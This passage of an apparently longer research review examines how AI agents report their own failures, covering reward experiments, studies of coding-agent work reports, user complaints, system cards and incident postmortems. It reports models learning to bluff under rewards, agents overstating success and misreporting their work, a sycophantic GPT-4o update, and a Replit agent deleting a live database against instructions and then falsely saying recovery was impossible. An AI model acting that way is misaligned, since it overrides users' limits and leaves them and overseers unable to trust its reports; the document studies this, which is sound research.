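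Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested rewards that a grader can only partly check. In one task, a model judges whether a short program is correct. The answer "buggy" earns r points if the model supplies an input that exposes the bug. The answer "correct" always earns b points, because in the experiment, as often in practice, the reward has no way to confirm it. If the model's attempts to expose a bug succeed with probability p, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns p × r on average and a bluff earns b. Honesty pays better when

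p × r ÷ b > 1.

If a model succeeds 73.5% of the time, the reward for giving a working example of a bug must be at least 1.36 times the reward for answering "correct" without support.

This ratio predicted the outcome of training fairly well. Across seven combinations of task and model, no run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time, while runs far enough below 1 usually did. The exceptions included logic puzzles in which the model must decide whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules, and bluffs by claiming without proof that it does. Some runs just below 1 recovered on these puzzles because practice made the model better at showing that a conclusion did not follow. To confirm this, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the check with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's original success rate. All nine lottery runs with a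 ratio below 1 ended in bluffing, whereas five of the nine matching runs with a real check stayed honest or recovered.

Raising the reward for reporting bugs eventually causes false alarms. At a reward ratio of 3, two programming models recognised 93% and 87% of buggy programs after training, but they also called about half of the correct programs buggy. In another run, the researchers trained a model only on buggy programs, and within 30 steps it called every correct program buggy. Training that rewards admissions of failure therefore has to include plenty of successful work, or the model may learn to report failure every time.

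A similar limit applies to training models to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues proposed deducting points for wrong answers to discourage guessing, and Bottman and Oblomkov tried such penalties on school mathematics. For a model that answers 70.1% of questions correctly, their formula gives a maximum penalty of about 2.3 points per wrong answer. A somewhat higher penalty did no lasting harm, but a penalty of about 9 points made the model almost stop answering.

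The bluffing models still contained the information they failed to report. For the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe before reinforcement learning and applied it to ten models that had since learned to bluff. Its AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99. But the scores had shifted so far that, with its original threshold, the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of the puzzles whose conclusion did not follow. A developer who used such a probe as an alarm would have to reset the threshold after each round of training.

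These experiments support the pessimistic view for cases where training rewards a convenient falsehood, but Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately designed the reward to do this. Their models were also small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the results come from single runs. Li and colleagues' results favour the optimistic view, since honesty about simple facts carried over to secrets never mentioned in training. But their model learned by imitating examples, not from a grader with blind spots.

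A more direct test would reward a model's reports only on failures that a grader can verify, then count how often the model admits to failures that the experimenters planted where the grader could not find them. The experimenters would also need evidence that the model knew about each planted failure. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes one way to get this evidence, which is to remove the pressure to lie and see whether the model then answers truthfully. If it still gives the false answer, it may be mistaken, and a reward for honesty would not help it notice the error.

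## Records of deployed agents and complaints from their users

Experiments show how agents report failures that researchers have arranged, but not how often agents make false reports in ordinary work. Session logs and user complaints give better evidence of that because they come from tasks that people wanted done for their own reasons, where a false report could lead someone to release broken software. A session log contains a user's messages, the agent's replies and usually its tool calls. A complaint, such as a post on a discussion site, contains what a user noticed and chose to describe.

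These records don't include a verified account of what went wrong. A benchmark can check the final state of a database, but someone reading an old log rarely has a copy of the server or files the agent worked on, so they have to infer the failure from the text. The people in the records are also not typical users, since the logs come from programmers who chose to publish their sessions and the complaints come from people who were annoyed enough to write them.

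### Misreports that developers objected to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 public code repositories. It defines misalignment as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back. The language model GPT-5.4 searched the sessions for such episodes, then rejected nearly half of its findings as poorly supported, leaving 16,118. Two experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

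In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported the status of its work, for example by saying an upload had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that it had failed. Tang and colleagues call this inaccurate self-reporting. Only failing to follow instructions (38.33%) and misreading intentions (26.95%) were more common, and one episode could have several labels. In roughly half of the episodes with inaccurate self-reporting, the cause was not clear from the log, so the agent may have ignored evidence of a failure or never looked for any.

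From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell while the share involving inaccurate self-reporting rose. That share could have risen even if agents misreported their work less often. For example, if episodes fell from 100 to 60 for the same number of messages, and misreports among them fell from 20 to 15, the share would rise from 20% to 25%.

Command-line sessions, in which developers tend to delegate broader tasks, also became more common late in the period. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 26.66% of episodes in those sessions, compared with 20.36% in code editors. When the researchers analysed the two settings separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

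### A random sample of work reports

A study of pushback misses every false report that the developer believed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, avoided this problem by sampling reports at random. They drew 500 sessions from SWE-chat, one of the two collections Tang and colleagues used, and took one work report from each session that contained any, leaving 435 reports after exclusions. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool results, and another verified the labels.

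Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it asserts more than the records establish. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. Most individual claims were faithful, however. The published detection results imply that about 21% of the claims with a clear label were unfaithful.

Many of these reports probably went unchallenged. Tang and colleagues' figures come to about 18 self-reporting episodes per 100 sessions. Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful report in about 32 of every 100 sessions they sampled, although they examined only one report per session. Yang and colleagues' broader definition explains part of the gap.

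An unfaithful claim can still be true. In one session, an agent investigating why an app played no sound stated as fact that one audio component was to blame. The record contained no evidence pointing to that component rather than several others, so the claim was unsupported, but it may well have been true. The 37.24% therefore does not measure how many reports contain a falsehood, let alone how many conceal a failed task.

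It is also not an estimate for all coding agents, because the developers had opted into public logging and sessions whose results they abandoned may have left no log. The SWE-chat sessions that Tang and colleagues describe date from January to April 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 or Opus 5, so current agents may report their work more accurately.

### What the false claims were about

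Yang and colleagues studied what agents misreport using a different set of cases, in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had then admitted the problem. In one case, a server kept failing because its database tables did not exist. The agent added calls to a routine that creates tables and told the user that this ensured the tables would exist. The agent re-examined the routine only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors. It then found that the routine discarded every database command, because each block of commands began with a comment.

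The agent had made the edit it described, but it had only inferred from this that the database would work. Code that it could have examined before writing the report contained evidence against this. The agent could have accurately reported that it had added the calls and that someone still needed to restart the server to test them.

The researchers sorted 339 such claims into four categories. Some claims belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

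| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | It said a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | It blamed one audio component without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | It called a new release healthy because of a check on an older version |

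Agents overstate success in several ways. Sometimes they leave out part of the work, such as by updating one form on a web page and overlooking another. Sometimes the work fails under a condition where the agent said it would succeed. An agent may also treat an intermediate result as proof of the final one. One agent tested a plugin with a simulated client, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start normally. The user immediately tried the plugin, and it hung.

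These claims often come with real evidence. The agent that used the wrong repository had passed 225 tests, so requiring passing tests before accepting "done" would not have caught the mistake. Catching it would have required checking whether the changes were in the requested repository.

### Errors that nobody admitted

The categories come only from errors that a user noticed and an agent conceded. They leave out false claims that the user believed, that the user fixed without comment, or that the agent continued to defend. This probably affects the proportions, because a developer discovers an overstated success soon after trying a new feature that does not work. A wrong explanation of an old bug can go unnoticed indefinitely if the repair works anyway. Overstated success may therefore make up less than 69.3% of all unfaithful claims.

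Every case in the set ends with an admission, so the same selection also prevents any conclusion about how readily agents admit errors. An admission does not prove that an error occurred, because models sometimes abandon correct answers under pressure. Yang and colleagues therefore checked each claim against the records, and they did not categorize 56 further claims because the records were insufficient to confirm or refute them.

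After a challenge, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns, with a median of three. The agent's recorded working time averaged 12.71 minutes, but the median was 5.57 because a few cases took very long. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages about these problems, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions.

These figures include the effects of the underlying fault as well as those of the false report. The agent that sent its changes to the wrong repository would have had to send them again even if it had noticed the mistake itself. An honest report would have saved the user the work of discovering the problem, but the study does not measure that work separately.

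### A second model that checks the report

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to check a report before the user responds to it. It splits the report into claims and compares each with the record of the work, guided by the four categories. The baseline used the same model and records but received only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. The counts in the table were calculated from the researchers' published percentages for 2,356 claims in 409 reports.

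| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged | 421 of 484 (87%) | 289 of 484 (60%) |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 42 of 1,872 (2.2%) | 78 of 1,872 (4.2%) |
| Share of alarms that are true | 91% | 79% |
| Unfaithful share of unflagged claims | 3.3% | 9.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for detecting unfaithful claims and one for recognising faithful ones. The other rows are more useful for deciding whether to use the detector. About 21% of all the claims are unfaithful, compared with 3.3% of those FaithDetector does not flag. The detector also raises roughly one false alarm per ten reports.

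FaithDetector raises some false alarms because it is too strict. In one case, an agent said that an installation command had created a file. The annotators accepted the claim because the file had not existed before and the command normally creates it, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed that the file was there.

The result is much better than that of the model judges in Advani's study of false success, whose best AUROC was 0.64. But Advani's judges had to decide whether a task had succeeded, which the record may not show, while FaithDetector has to decide whether the record supports a statement. GPT-6 Astra is also newer than the models Advani tested. Yang and colleagues caution that their human labels may share errors with the detector. Their comparison also does not separate the improvement due to the categories from that due to checking claims one by one.

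FaithDetector's success shows that the record usually contains enough information to expose an unfaithful claim. For these reports, evidence of the problem was available, but the agent's account did not reflect it. The detector is a separate program, so it can warn a user but does not make the agent better at reporting on itself.

### What users complain about

Complaints cover agents whose logs are private, and they record what users regard as failures. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for delegation failures, in which an agent acting for a user doesn't do the task the way the user expects. A language model found 6,623 of these in 4,367 posts and assigned them to 23 categories.

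Four of the categories concern misrepresentation, and together they account for 17.3% of the failures.

| What the agent misrepresented | Share of all failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its own actions | 10.3% | It claimed to have updated 15 files but had missed one |
| The state of its environment | 3.2% | It says a service is running when it is not |
| Its tools | 3.1% | It said it could not send email, although it had a connection to Gmail |
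| Its sources | 0.8% | It cites a source that does not contain the quotation |

The email example is a false alarm, because the agent reported that it couldn't do something it could, as the bank agent did when it claimed it could not access account balances. Larger groups of complaints were about agents that wasted resources or stopped at the wrong time (29.0%) and agents that did not follow instructions or plans (26.8%).

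These percentages don't measure the chance that a task will go wrong, because people write about failures that are unusual, damaging or infuriating, and cannot write about those they never notice. Mittal and colleagues tested how closely complaints match experience by showing 73 experienced users descriptions of the failures and asking whether they had encountered them. The ranking based on their answers had almost no correlation with the ranking on Reddit (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Excessive flattery or apology made up only 1.3% of the reported failures, but 13 of the 16 participants who were asked about it had experienced it.

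The survey also misses failures that escaped notice, which may matter most. Participants expected more serious failures to be harder to spot, and agents' false accounts of their own actions were among those they rated both serious and hard to notice. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) found a compatible pattern in earlier Reddit discussions of seven chatbots, where on average 61.3% of the reported problems concerned whether the chatbot worked correctly and reliably. They suggest that users mostly report what is immediately apparent, such as factual errors and service interruptions.

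Mittal and colleagues excluded outages and slow responses, so their data contain little about degraded service. They also set their classifier to avoid wrong labels, which meant it found only about two thirds of the failures that human readers identified in a test sample.

### What developers publish

Developers have far more records than outside researchers do, and they publish some results in system cards, which describe a model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks that the company's staff or systems had given to Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

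That total combines false claims of completion with other misconduct, such as exceeding the agent's permissions, and a ratio alone does not give either model's rate. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the flags depended on that reasoning, some of the decline could mean that misconduct was harder to detect, rather than less common.

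Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Their system card gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to a summary on the blog of the company Digital Applied (2026). This second-hand figure suggests a large improvement, but its meaning depends on what the test counts as dishonest and how much of the summarised work had gone wrong.

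In OverclaimBench, by contrast, Fable 5 gave a misleading report after about three quarters of its incomplete file reviews. Both results can be true, because a short coding task may be much easier to summarize accurately than a review of hundreds of files.

### Why these records give no hit rate

None of the three studies of deployed use counted the failures that agents disclosed, so they can't be used to calculate what share of failures agents report. Tang and colleagues recorded an episode only if the developer objected, and a developer has less reason to object when the agent says "the upload failed". They found that the agent corrected itself in 2.99% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution. The true share of self-corrected mistakes could be much higher, because a mistake that the agent finds and reports before the developer complains may not be recorded as an episode. Mittal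 and colleagues explicitly excluded success stories.

Yang and colleagues come closest, because they labelled faithful claims as well as unfaithful ones. However, a statement that a test still fails and a statement that the agent edited a file would both count as faithful, and the published totals do not separate them. Suppose that 120 of the 162 unfaithful reports concealed a failed task. The hit rate would be 20% if 30 other reports had admitted a failure, and 60% if 180 had. Both rates are compatible with the finding that 37.24% of reports contained an unfaithful claim.

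Sorting the faithful claims would show which ones admitted a failure, but it would not reveal failures that the reports omitted. An agent that skips a test and does not mention it has made no claim to label. The developers' figures have similar gaps. OpenAI's flags are a count of misconduct. A 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries would imply a high hit rate only if all the summarised work contained a failure that the agent should have disclosed. To calculate a hit rate for deployed agents, researchers would have to sample tasks at random, establish independently which ones failed, and read what the agent told the user about each failure.

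## Case reports of malfunctions in service

Session logs rarely establish what caused a failure. Postmortems, which operators write after investigating an incident, often do, and they can also show when the problem began and when it was discovered. One reliable case report is enough to prove that a kind of failure happens and to show how people found it. Case reports cannot show how often it happens, however many there are, because operators tend to publish postmortems after many customers have complained, and journalists prefer costly or absurd cases. Faults that monitoring catches within an hour seldom get a public report, so published cases overrepresent malfunctions that automatic checks missed and people later discovered.

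### Three bugs behind the same complaint

In August 2025, users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the decline to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

The first appeared on 5 August, when software began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this more common, and 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong.

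On 25 August, a misconfiguration on another group of servers occasionally caused the model to assign a high probability to tokens that clearly did not fit. An English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The remaining bug affected the step in which ordinary software randomly picks the next token from the more likely candidates. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find those candidates. A fault in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method drop the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug behaved differently when debugging tools were running.

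Anthropic mentions no warning from Claude, and the model had little to base one on. A misrouted request contains the same words as a correctly routed one. When the software drops the most likely token, the second choice is usually reasonable, and the software sometimes picks it by chance in normal operation too. Only the stray Thai word left a clear trace, because it became part of the text the model continued from. Claude could have commented on it, but Cetoli's experiment with replaced words suggests that a model in this position would rarely explain it correctly.

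Anthropic's monitoring included benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and releases to small groups first. These missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that works around a fault can still finish a benchmark problem, so the fault doesn't show in the score. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the bugs harder to reproduce.

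Complaints led Anthropic to investigate, but not until late August. The early ones were hard to interpret because a small share of degraded answers barely changes the overall complaint rate. Suppose users complain about 1% of normal answers and 10% of degraded ones. If 0.8% of answers are degraded, the overall rate rises from 1% to 1.07%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. If 16% are degraded, it rises to 2.44%. Complaints about Claude jumped on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect the jump with that day's traffic change because such changes were routine.

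On 4 September, 30 days after the misrouting began, Anthropic's engineers deployed a fix. The company's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), announced on 12 September that the company had deployed mitigations for every cause. The routing fix did not reach the last outside platform until 18 September, so even a customer who read the announcement could have been slightly misled about the state of the service.

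### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. No server or tool had broken, but the update violated OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave, which already discouraged sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

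OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of what caused the sycophancy. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

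OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The problem was discovered much faster than the Claude bugs, presumably because the change affected everyone who used the updated model. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

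User feedback probably helped cause the fault as well as reveal it. A thumbs-up records only that someone liked an answer, and people often like flattery. A written complaint can describe what is wrong with the answer.

The updated model had no copy of its predecessor's answers to compare with its own. It might still have described its new sycophancy if asked, since Betley and colleagues found that models trained to take risks could describe themselves as risk-seeking. But sycophancy is hard to diagnose by asking, because a sycophantic model may agree with whatever the questioner already suspects. Users also had no particular reason to ask, because OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance.

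### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Anthropic received another wave of complaints in 2026. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes, this time in the product built around the model. In one of them, on 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning because long pauses made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April, after users said they would rather wait for better answers.

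A change on 26 March introduced a bug. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, to save computation. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.

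On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After complaints prompted broader tests, one showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Claude could have quoted the length limit, which was in its input, but it could not have known from one conversation that the limit made its code worse. It might have noticed the gap left by the deleted reasoning, since its past actions were still there without the thinking behind them, but nothing marked the gap as a fault.

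Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the deletion bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how reasoning was displayed suppressed it in most of the sessions that engineers tried. InfoQ (2026) also points out that staff were using different builds from customers. Finding the cause took over a week.

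Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code changes and the related code. Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. A model can therefore find a fault in code that a copy running inside the product would have no reason to see. The test covered only one bug, whose location engineers already knew, and did not measure how many false alarms such a reviewer would raise.

Some users gathered evidence that no single conversation could provide. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had previously researched a problem before editing code, but had begun to edit first. Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she reported. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible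 to identify the problems.

The change in default reasoning was different because the company had announced it in the product. The company later added notices at startup and a visible control, but most users kept the lower setting.

After these incidents, both companies added checks for the faults they had missed. For example, Anthropic now tests Claude's output for unexpected characters before deployment, and OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy. These checks gradually build a list of known faults like the one a car's diagnostic system starts with, but each fault was added only after it had affected customers.

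### A database that could be restored

Operators' postmortems describe faults that the system did not report. In other cases, the system described its own malfunction incorrectly.

Replit sells an agent that builds software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with it when the agent deleted the app's live database. According to his company, SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, to leave the code alone.

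The agent was evasive at first, telling Lemkin in a message quoted by PC Gamer that the database appeared empty and that something must have cleared it since his last login. When he asked whether it had deleted the data without permission, it said it had. It also said the data couldn't be restored because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin reported in a post that he tried the restore function anyway and it worked. The post is reproduced in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025).

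The agent's confession mixed true, false and uncheckable statements. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, and the successful restore disproved the claim that the data was permanently lost. According to Fortune (2025), the agent also wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. Nobody can check that from the conversation, because a model can write a plausible description of panic whatever is happening inside it.

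SaaStr gives a simpler explanation for the mistake about recovery: the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Replit has since given it access. This explains why the agent didn't know whether a restore would work, but not why it claimed to know. If it had accurately said that it couldn't tell whether a backup existed, Lemkin would have gone to the restore function or to Replit's staff. Instead, it gave him a reason to stop trying, as did the bank agent that wrongly said it could not access account balances.

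The evidence is weaker than in the earlier cases because most of the details come from Lemkin and messages he published. NDTV reported at the time that Masad had promised a postmortem.

Missing information may not explain every false self-report. According to NDTV, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had falsely told a programmer that it had not made a change.

### Why a model does not know about its own deployment

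In August 2025, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. After the account was restored, Grok told some users who asked what had happened that X had suspended it for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025) lists other explanations it gave, including technical bugs, the platform's rules on hateful conduct, and wrong answers that users had flagged. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* reports that Grok, replying to a reporter from the news agency AFP, attributed the suspension to a July update that had loosened its filters. NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X?* quotes another reply, in which Grok said that the suspension had never happened and that a screenshot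 of it was fake.

Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said Grok did not know the reason for it. No official explanation followed, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of Grok's answers was right. Several of them could be true together, but the denial contradicts all the others. The disagreement was at least a sign that Grok might be guessing, as it is when a chatbot gives different answers to the same trivia question.

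Some experiments have found that models have a limited and unreliable sensitivity to their own activations. Otherwise, a model answering a question about itself can draw only on its training, which ended before the events in question, and its input, which consists of the operator's instructions, the conversation and whatever its tools return. The reason for a suspension, the server handling a request, the existence of a backup and last night's change to the software are facts stored in company databases or known to employees. Unless someone supplies them, the model lacks the answer and may respond with a plausible guess.

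A chatbot may have no information that anything has happened to it, as Grok's denial illustrates. Users can easily miss this because people usually know a good deal about their own circumstances. An employee locked out of an office, for example, knows that it happened even if she doesn't know why.

Operators can supply some of these facts. Replit gave its agent the documentation, and a company could let its chatbot look up the current status of the service. The lookup would announce faults that would otherwise be hidden from the model, and models report announced faults much more reliably. But the operator has to know about the fault first. For most of August 2025, Anthropic had not identified any of the bugs affecting Claude, so a status lookup would not have revealed them.

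### A collision that the car misclassified

A driverless car has sensors for its surroundings and its own motion, so it can detect a collision without relying on an operator, but it can still misinterpret the data. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, and she ended up underneath it.

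Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's report of January 2024 includes a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent. The investigators found that the taxi had detected a collision but classified it as a side impact. Its software responded by trying to pull over out of traffic, and the taxi dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) before it stopped again. According to Exponent, one camera had her legs in view, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

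The system therefore had evidence of the true situation, but that evidence did not reach the part that chose the response. The models that guessed "apple" made a similar mistake, but a person could still have questioned their diagnosis. The taxi acted on its diagnosis within seconds. It pulled over, which is a sensible precaution after a minor side collision, but here it made the woman's injuries worse. Staying still until a person had looked would have been safer.

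Cruise's staff learned of the dragging by the following morning, partly from the vehicle's video. The company's early statements to the press mentioned the braking but not the dragging. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles.

### Who noticed first

None of these accounts records the AI system correctly warning of a problem before a person raised it. This is unsurprising given how such cases come to be published, and it is not evidence that systems never give such warnings. The people who noticed the problems could compare the system's behaviour with something outside it: how Claude had answered a month earlier, what happened when Lemkin pressed the restore button, or video of the street.

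Complaints were a slow and imprecise way to detect the faults. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem before anyone could identify it, and Anthropic twice spent weeks separating reports of real faults from the usual complaints. For the first three cases, the table gives the time from the start of the fault to the first fix or mitigation.

| Case | Fault | The system's own account | Who noticed first | Time | How people found the cause |
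|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2025 | Misrouted requests and two bugs in token generation | No warning mentioned | Users | 30 days for the misrouting | Engineers investigated after persistent complaints |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | An update made the model sycophantic | No warning mentioned | Expert testers, vaguely, before release | 2 days after full release | OpenAI reviewed the combined training changes; its assessment was preliminary |
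| Claude Code, 2026 | Less reasoning by default, deleted reasoning, a harmful length limit | No warning from Claude mentioned; the product announced the first change | Users | 34, 15 and 4 days | Users sent examples; engineers traced the bug and tested the instructions line by line |
| Replit, 2025 | The agent deleted a live database and misreported the chance of recovery | Admitted the deletion when asked; said recovery was impossible | The user | About a day to disprove the claim | The user tried the restore function |
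| Grok, 2025 | X suspended the account, and Grok gave conflicting reasons | Several explanations and a denial | Users | Unknown | No official explanation |
| Cruise, 2023 | The car misclassified a collision and dragged a pedestrian | Classified the collision as a side impact | People at the scene | Staff knew by the next morning | Investigators analysed video and vehicle data |

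## Studies of the people who rely on the system

In most of the published incidents, people noticed the malfunction before any system reported it. Even if a system reports its own fault, a user must still notice the warning, understand it and act on it, which is the last of the four steps from fault to warning. How users respond depends partly on what they expect. Someone who assumes that an AI system would report its failures will take the absence of a warning as a sign that the work is sound.

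### What users expect to be told

There is little direct evidence on how many people expect an AI system to notice its own errors and mention them. Two large US surveys from May 2025 asked about mistakes and checking, but neither set out to measure this expectation. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% found its results very trustworthy. About three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they check its output at least some of the time.

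*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people who used a chatbot at least once a month. About 80% had received false information from one in the previous 30 days. When the topic was health, 79% thought it important to know that a chatbot was not confident in its answer, compared with 42% for games and entertainment. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People apparently want a chatbot to tell them when it is unsure without having to ask.

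Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who were regular users. One liked the idea that "the system can recognize whether it's fully accurate or not". She took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer, so she didn't need to. Others took it to mean the chance that the answer was right, or how closely it followed its source, and several switched between meanings during the interview. The sample is too small and narrow to show how common each interpretation is, but users who think a confident answer has already been checked have a reason not to check it themselves.

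In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) inserted expressions of doubt at random into some of the answers of a fictional AI search engine, then asked 186 people why the system had expressed doubt. Of these, 102 took the stock phrases for genuine self-reports. They thought the system had been unable to answer that particular question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few others suspected that it was trying to avoid liability.

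People's reports of their own checking may be unreliable. In the same experiment, participants said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, depending on the group, but they had opened a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the titles as reading the sources.

### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

Pilots and plant operators have worked with imperfect alarms for decades, so the best evidence on how people treat warnings comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. One of its central topics is automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less than its reliability warrants. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete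 for a person's attention, affects experts as well as novices, and does not go away with practice alone.

In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and occasionally missed a malfunction. Volunteers whose automation was consistently reliable noticed far fewer of the missed malfunctions than those whose automation alternated between good and poor spells. When watching the gauges was their only task, volunteers noticed nearly all of them. People who hand a job to an AI agent so they can do something else are in the situation that produced complacency.

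People can err by ignoring an alarm when it sounds or by trusting it too much when it is silent. The engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer called acting on an alarm "compliance" and trusting its silence "reliance". In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested whether false alarms reduce only compliance and missed failures reduce only reliance. In their study, 32 students tracked a target while an automated aid monitored a system for them. An aid prone to misses mainly reduced the students' reliance, while an aid prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and hurt overall performance more.

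Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore most of the failures a good detector finds. In 1995, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true. Only 27% of the alarms from the strong detector described earlier are true. If its users checked 27% of its alarms at random, they would find about 48 of the 200 failures, so the share of failures caught would fall from 90% to 24%.

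A weak detector can be worse than none if users trust the absence of an alarm too much. Suppose a user without a detector checks a quarter of the tasks at random and finds 50 of the 200 failures. With the weak detector, which has a hit rate of 20%, the user checks only the tasks that raise an alarm and finds 40. The user also checks just 530 tasks instead of 2,500, and may feel better protected.

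In most alarm experiments, participants soon learn whether the alarm was right. Chatbot users often never learn whether the system malfunctioned, so experience may do little to correct how much they trust it when it reports no problem. Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a guide for product designers, calls errors that neither the user nor the system detects "background errors". It says user feedback is unlikely to reveal them and recommends a dedicated testing process.

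### What changes when a chatbot expresses doubt

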